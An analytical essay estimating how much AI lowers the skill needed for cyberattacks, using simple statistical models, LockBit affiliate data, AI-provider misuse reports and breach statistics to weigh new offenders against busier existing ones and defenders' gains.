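Suppose 100,000 people want to break into companies, and their skill follows a normal distribution. If a break-in requires skill three standard deviations above the group's average, about 135 of them have enough. If AI lowers the requirement to two standard deviations, about 2,275 do, roughly 17 times as many.

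A bell curve has very few people far above the average, so the effect depends heavily on how difficult the attack was to begin with:

| Skill required (standard deviations above average) | People with enough skill before | People with enough skill after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 4 to 3 | 3 | 135 | 43-fold |
| Falls from 3 to 2 | 135 | 2,275 | 17-fold |
| Falls from 2 to 1 | 2,275 | 15,866 | 7-fold |
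| Falls from 1 to 0 | 15,866 | 50,000 | 3-fold |

These numbers are invented. Real attackers' skill may not follow a bell curve, and it is unclear whether AI lowers the skill requirement by a tenth of a standard deviation or by two. The chatbots in RAND's trial may have barely lowered it, while the agents of late 2026 probably lower it more. N could also grow, because some people who never considered hacking may try it once it looks easy.

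### When another obstacle cancels the increase

If one in ten skilled people gets past the remaining obstacles, the number of capable attackers in the main example rises from about 14 to about 228. This is still a 17-fold increase, because an obstacle that stops the same share of newcomers and experts lowers both numbers without changing the ratio between them.

The result is very different if the newcomers are worse at everything else too. Suppose that laundering a ransom takes much the same talents as breaking in, and requires ability 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. Before AI, all 135 people who could break in could also launder the money. Afterwards, 2,275 people can break in, but only 256 of them can launder the money, so the number of capable extortionists less than doubles.

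A shortage of victims can also limit the damage. Suppose criminals can hijack 1,000 poorly protected servers each year to mine cryptocurrency, and only one criminal can profit from each server. If there are 135 criminals, each gets about seven servers. If their number grows to 2,275, more than half get none, and the total number of hijacked servers stays the same. Stolen data is different because several criminals can copy the same files.

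Hughes and colleagues found signs of such obstacles on cybercrime forums. They argue that technical skill matters only marginally to most crime there, because ready-made scripts are easy to find. Success, they say, depends more on administration, managing customers and turning the proceeds into usable money. From January 2026, forum members often announced they had finished an AI-assisted project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Some romance scammers also said they were losing victims to chatbots. These obstacles matter much less to a spy or a saboteur, who doesn't need to earn anything from an attack.

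### What happened when criminals could rent ransomware

Criminals could already avoid building their own tools before AI. Jawwad's *The rise of Ransomware-as-a-Service* describes how ransomware attackers used to write their own malicious software and negotiate with victims themselves. Some spread the software with exploit kits, which are packages of ready-made attacks on common software.

According to Hughes and colleagues, criminal tools were at first hard to use, so a second market developed for help with using them. Sellers then found it more profitable to offer the tool and the help together as a service. Groups began to specialise, for example in breaking into networks and selling the access, and poorly paid workers with almost no technical skill could do parts of the job. *Vendor Communication Themes in Darknet Ransomware-as-a-Service (RaaS) Advertisements*, a preprint, notes that sellers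 now market ransomware as pre-built and user-friendly.

British police obtained unusually good evidence of how the customers of one such service fared. LockBit rented ransomware to criminals known as affiliates until an international operation took over its systems in February 2024. The affiliates' results come from the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*:

| Stage | Affiliates | Share of those who joined |
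|---|---|---|
| Joined | 194 | 100% |
| Built at least one attack | 148 | 76% |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 | 61% |
| Apparently received a ransom | 80 | 41% |

LockBit's affiliates didn't need to write their own ransomware, yet up to 114 of them paid thousands to join and apparently never earned anything. About a quarter of all affiliates never built an attack. These failures are an example of the obstacles that f represents, although the figures don't cover people who considered joining and decided against it.

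The service still did enormous damage. Affiliates used it to build more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024, and at least 2,110 victims entered some form of negotiation. TRM Labs' *UK's NCA, U.S. DOJ, FBI and Europol Disrupt Lockbit Ransomware Group* estimates that LockBit's administrators and affiliates received over $200 million in bitcoin from 2022 onwards. The National Crime Agency's *NCA leads international investigation targeting world's most harmful ransomware group* puts victims' losses over four years, including the cost of recovery, in the billions, far more than the criminals gained. Attacks can also do serious harm without earning a ransom, for example by shutting down a hospital.

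Police action then made the service much less attractive. By May 2024, the number of active affiliates had fallen to 69, and average monthly LockBit attacks in the UK had dropped by 73%. The National Crime Agency says the remaining affiliates seemed less sophisticated and did less harm. Officials had blamed LockBit for a quarter of all ransomware attacks, according to The Record's *Police plan week of LockBit revelations after capturing ‘unprecedented’ intelligence*, but the security company Group-IB still counted 10% more ransomware incidents worldwide in 2024 than in 2023. Some affiliates may have moved to LockBit's competitors.

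We can't tell from LockBit's records how much rented ransomware increased the number of offenders, because nobody knows how many of the 194 affiliates could have written their own. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Affiliates still had to break into a victim's network and negotiate with the victim. An AI agent can help with both, so it might get more people past the stages at which affiliates failed. Police could also disable LockBit by seizing its servers, which wouldn't work against thousands of people running their own copies of an open-weight model.

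### New offenders and busier ones

Harm can rise sharply without any new attackers. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous.

In the money-laundering example, AI raised the number of capable extortionists from 135 to 256. Suppose each of the original 135 used to make ten attacks a year and now makes twenty, while each of the 121 newcomers makes two. The original group adds 1,350 attacks and the newcomers add 242, so the original group accounts for 85% of the increase. If laundering were no obstacle, 2,140 newcomers would add 4,280 attacks and account for about three-quarters of the increase.

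If a small group carries out most attacks, police could prevent a large share of them by arresting 30 people, but the same number of arrests would achieve little against thousands of occasional offenders. The number of attacks built by each LockBit affiliate varied widely. Affiliates who built any attacks built about 47 each on average, while one who had attacked a children's hospital went on to build another 127.

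Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind concluded in 2025 that AI mainly added speed and scale to cyberattacks. They had studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges but only one of the 12 hardest. Current models are far more capable, so the test results no longer support that conclusion. The researchers also expected this to change. They argued that the main danger was that AI would sharply reduce the cost of stages, such as finding unknown flaws, that had limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups.

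### What Anthropic's risk scores measure

The best-known sign of a growing threat comes from the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding together ratings of how threatening the user appeared, how much Claude contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six.

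Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches, analysed 793 accounts from an earlier version of the same data and reports that Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of them as high or critical risk. The rise in risk was therefore mainly from low to medium.

Guru and colleagues also found that users' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of their score (r = 0.28), with differences in skill accounting for about 8% of the variation. This fits the view that AI lets less skilled people do dangerous things. But the way Anthropic chose the accounts could also weaken the correlation. If investigators notice beginners only when those beginners do something alarming, the sample will contain few harmless beginners, and skill will appear to matter less than it does.

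The scores could have risen without any increase in the number of attackers. A percentage can go up because there are more dangerous users or because harmless ones left. Part of the score also reflects Claude's contribution, so a person who made the same requests with a better model could score higher.

Better detection alone could produce the whole change. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk users are active in both halves of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 20% of each group, so it bans 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk users, and a third of the banned accounts are higher risk. In the second half, it improves its methods and catches 50% of the higher-risk users but still only 20% of the low-risk ones. It then bans 250 higher-risk and 200 low-risk users, and the higher-risk share rises to 56%, even though neither group has grown.

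But Guru and colleagues also point to a change in what people asked for. Requests for help finding accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9% and requests for help with automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while requests for help building tools fell by 12%. This is some evidence of a real shift towards live attacks, but it isn't conclusive, because a provider that got better at spotting live attacks would see the same pattern.

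### What breach statistics can count

Breach statistics come from victims and investigators, so they don't depend on which accounts an AI company catches. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) describes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from almost 100 contributors, including police forces, insurance brokers and reinsurers. This is the most Verizon has examined in one report, but the total depends partly on how many cases the contributors share, so the proportions are more informative.

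In Anthropic's data, phishing, which tricks people into handing over passwords or opening malicious files, made up 44% of the AI-assisted methods for getting into a network. Yet phishing was the way in for 16% of breaches, the same share as a year earlier. Verizon suggests that AI may help weaker groups write better English without making their attacks on organisations more successful. Phishing could also have increased without changing its share if other kinds of attack increased just as fast.

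Attacks on software flaws appeared in 32% of breaches, up from 18%. AI may have helped, since such attacks made up 32% of the AI-assisted methods for getting in. But the typical organisation also had 50% more critical flaws to patch than the year before, which would have made attacks easier even without AI.

Verizon also checked whether AI was giving attackers unusual abilities. For the median technique in Anthropic's data, 55 known malicious programs or hacking tools could already do it. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one such program or tool, or none. AI was therefore mostly helping people do things that existing software could already do. The data don't show whether this meant experts working faster or beginners catching up.

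All of this evidence is already old. The breaches in Verizon's data date from October 2024 to November 2025, and Verizon acknowledges in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that they predate the latest frontier models. The statistics are good evidence against a sudden change in 2025, but they can't rule one out in 2026.

IBM's 2026 figures suggest a faster change. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports IBM's finding that attackers used AI in one in four breaches, a 56% increase that implies a share of about 16% the year before. But this figure also measures breaches rather than attackers, so it would rise if established criminals started using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, even if there were no new attackers.

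Ransomware statistics are also a poor guide to the number of attackers. Gangs name victims on "leak sites" to pressure them, and Group-IB counted 5,066 such victims in 2024. Many victims never appear there, and The Record mentions evidence that the true number could be orders of magnitude higher. The sites can also exaggerate a gang's activity. After police seized its systems, LockBit filled a new site with old victims and claimed credit for attacks made with other ransomware. Counting gangs instead doesn't help much, because hundreds of newcomers could join existing gangs without changing the total. LockBit would count as one gang even though 194 people had used its services.

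### Whether attackers' lack of skill ever protected most targets

Lowering the skill requirement matters less if most targets were already easy to attack, and there is a lot of evidence that they were. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days. Companies' outside suppliers took almost eight months to correct half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions found in cloud accounts.

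Once inside a system, intruders often don't need to exploit a software flaw to gain more access. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* notes that 83% of incidents in which attackers gained extra privileges involved no software vulnerability. The Center publishes recommended security settings, so it has an interest in stressing bad ones, but the figure comes from Verizon.

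Breach data overstates the point somewhat because it leaves out attackers who failed for lack of skill. Still, if attacking a typical small business requires only the skill of an average would-be criminal, tens of thousands of the 100,000 people in the model could already do it, so AI couldn't add very many more.

Irregular's explanation for why criminals haven't attacked more of these businesses is that capable attackers had better targets. The economics of a single attack support this. Suppose an attack takes $2,000 worth of a criminal's time and one in 20 attempts earns $20,000. Each attempt earns $1,000 on average, less than it costs, so a sensible criminal won't bother. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same attack becomes profitable, even though the criminal is no more skilled and the target's defences haven't changed.

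This argument makes newcomers seem less worrying and existing criminals more so. Falling ransomware income, however, makes attacks less worthwhile. Verizon reports that 69% of victims didn't pay and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. In the example, the cheaper attack would stop being worthwhile if fewer than one attempt in 40 earned $20,000.

### What defenders gain from the same tools

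Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and in the model this raises the skill an attack requires. Suppose AI lowers the requirement from three standard deviations to two, and better defences then raise it to 2.5. About 621 people would have enough skill, 4.6 times the number before AI instead of 17 times. If better defences pushed the requirement above three, fewer people could carry out the attack than before AI.

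Guru and colleagues expect a difficult transition, but they think defenders will benefit more than attackers in the long run because developers will be able to find bugs before they release new code. Software makers also have a built-in advantage, since repairing one flaw can protect every customer who installs the fix, while an attacker who relied on that flaw has to find another.

Irregular is less optimistic about the balance between attackers and defenders, because an attacker can choose the weakest point while a defender has to review every change and investigate every alarm, including false ones. It still thinks AI can help defenders test their systems continuously and notice risky changes early, and that each added layer of protection reduces what attackers gain from further effort.

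Finding flaws faster won't help much if organisations are slow to install the repairs. Suppose an organisation takes 43 days to install an update, and attackers need 30 days to work out how to exploit the flaw that the update fixes. The organisation is exposed for 13 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the organisation is exposed for 42 days, and it would have to install updates within two weeks to get back to 13. Verizon says that attackers using AI have already cut the time they need to exploit known flaws from months to hours.

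AI could therefore widen the security gap between organisations. Verizon describes a "security poverty line", below which organisations can't afford adequate protection, and warns that even automating simple attacks could widen this divide. A company whose supplier updates its software automatically might become harder to attack than before AI. A clinic that relies on a part-time technician could face both newcomers and experienced criminals who used to ignore it.
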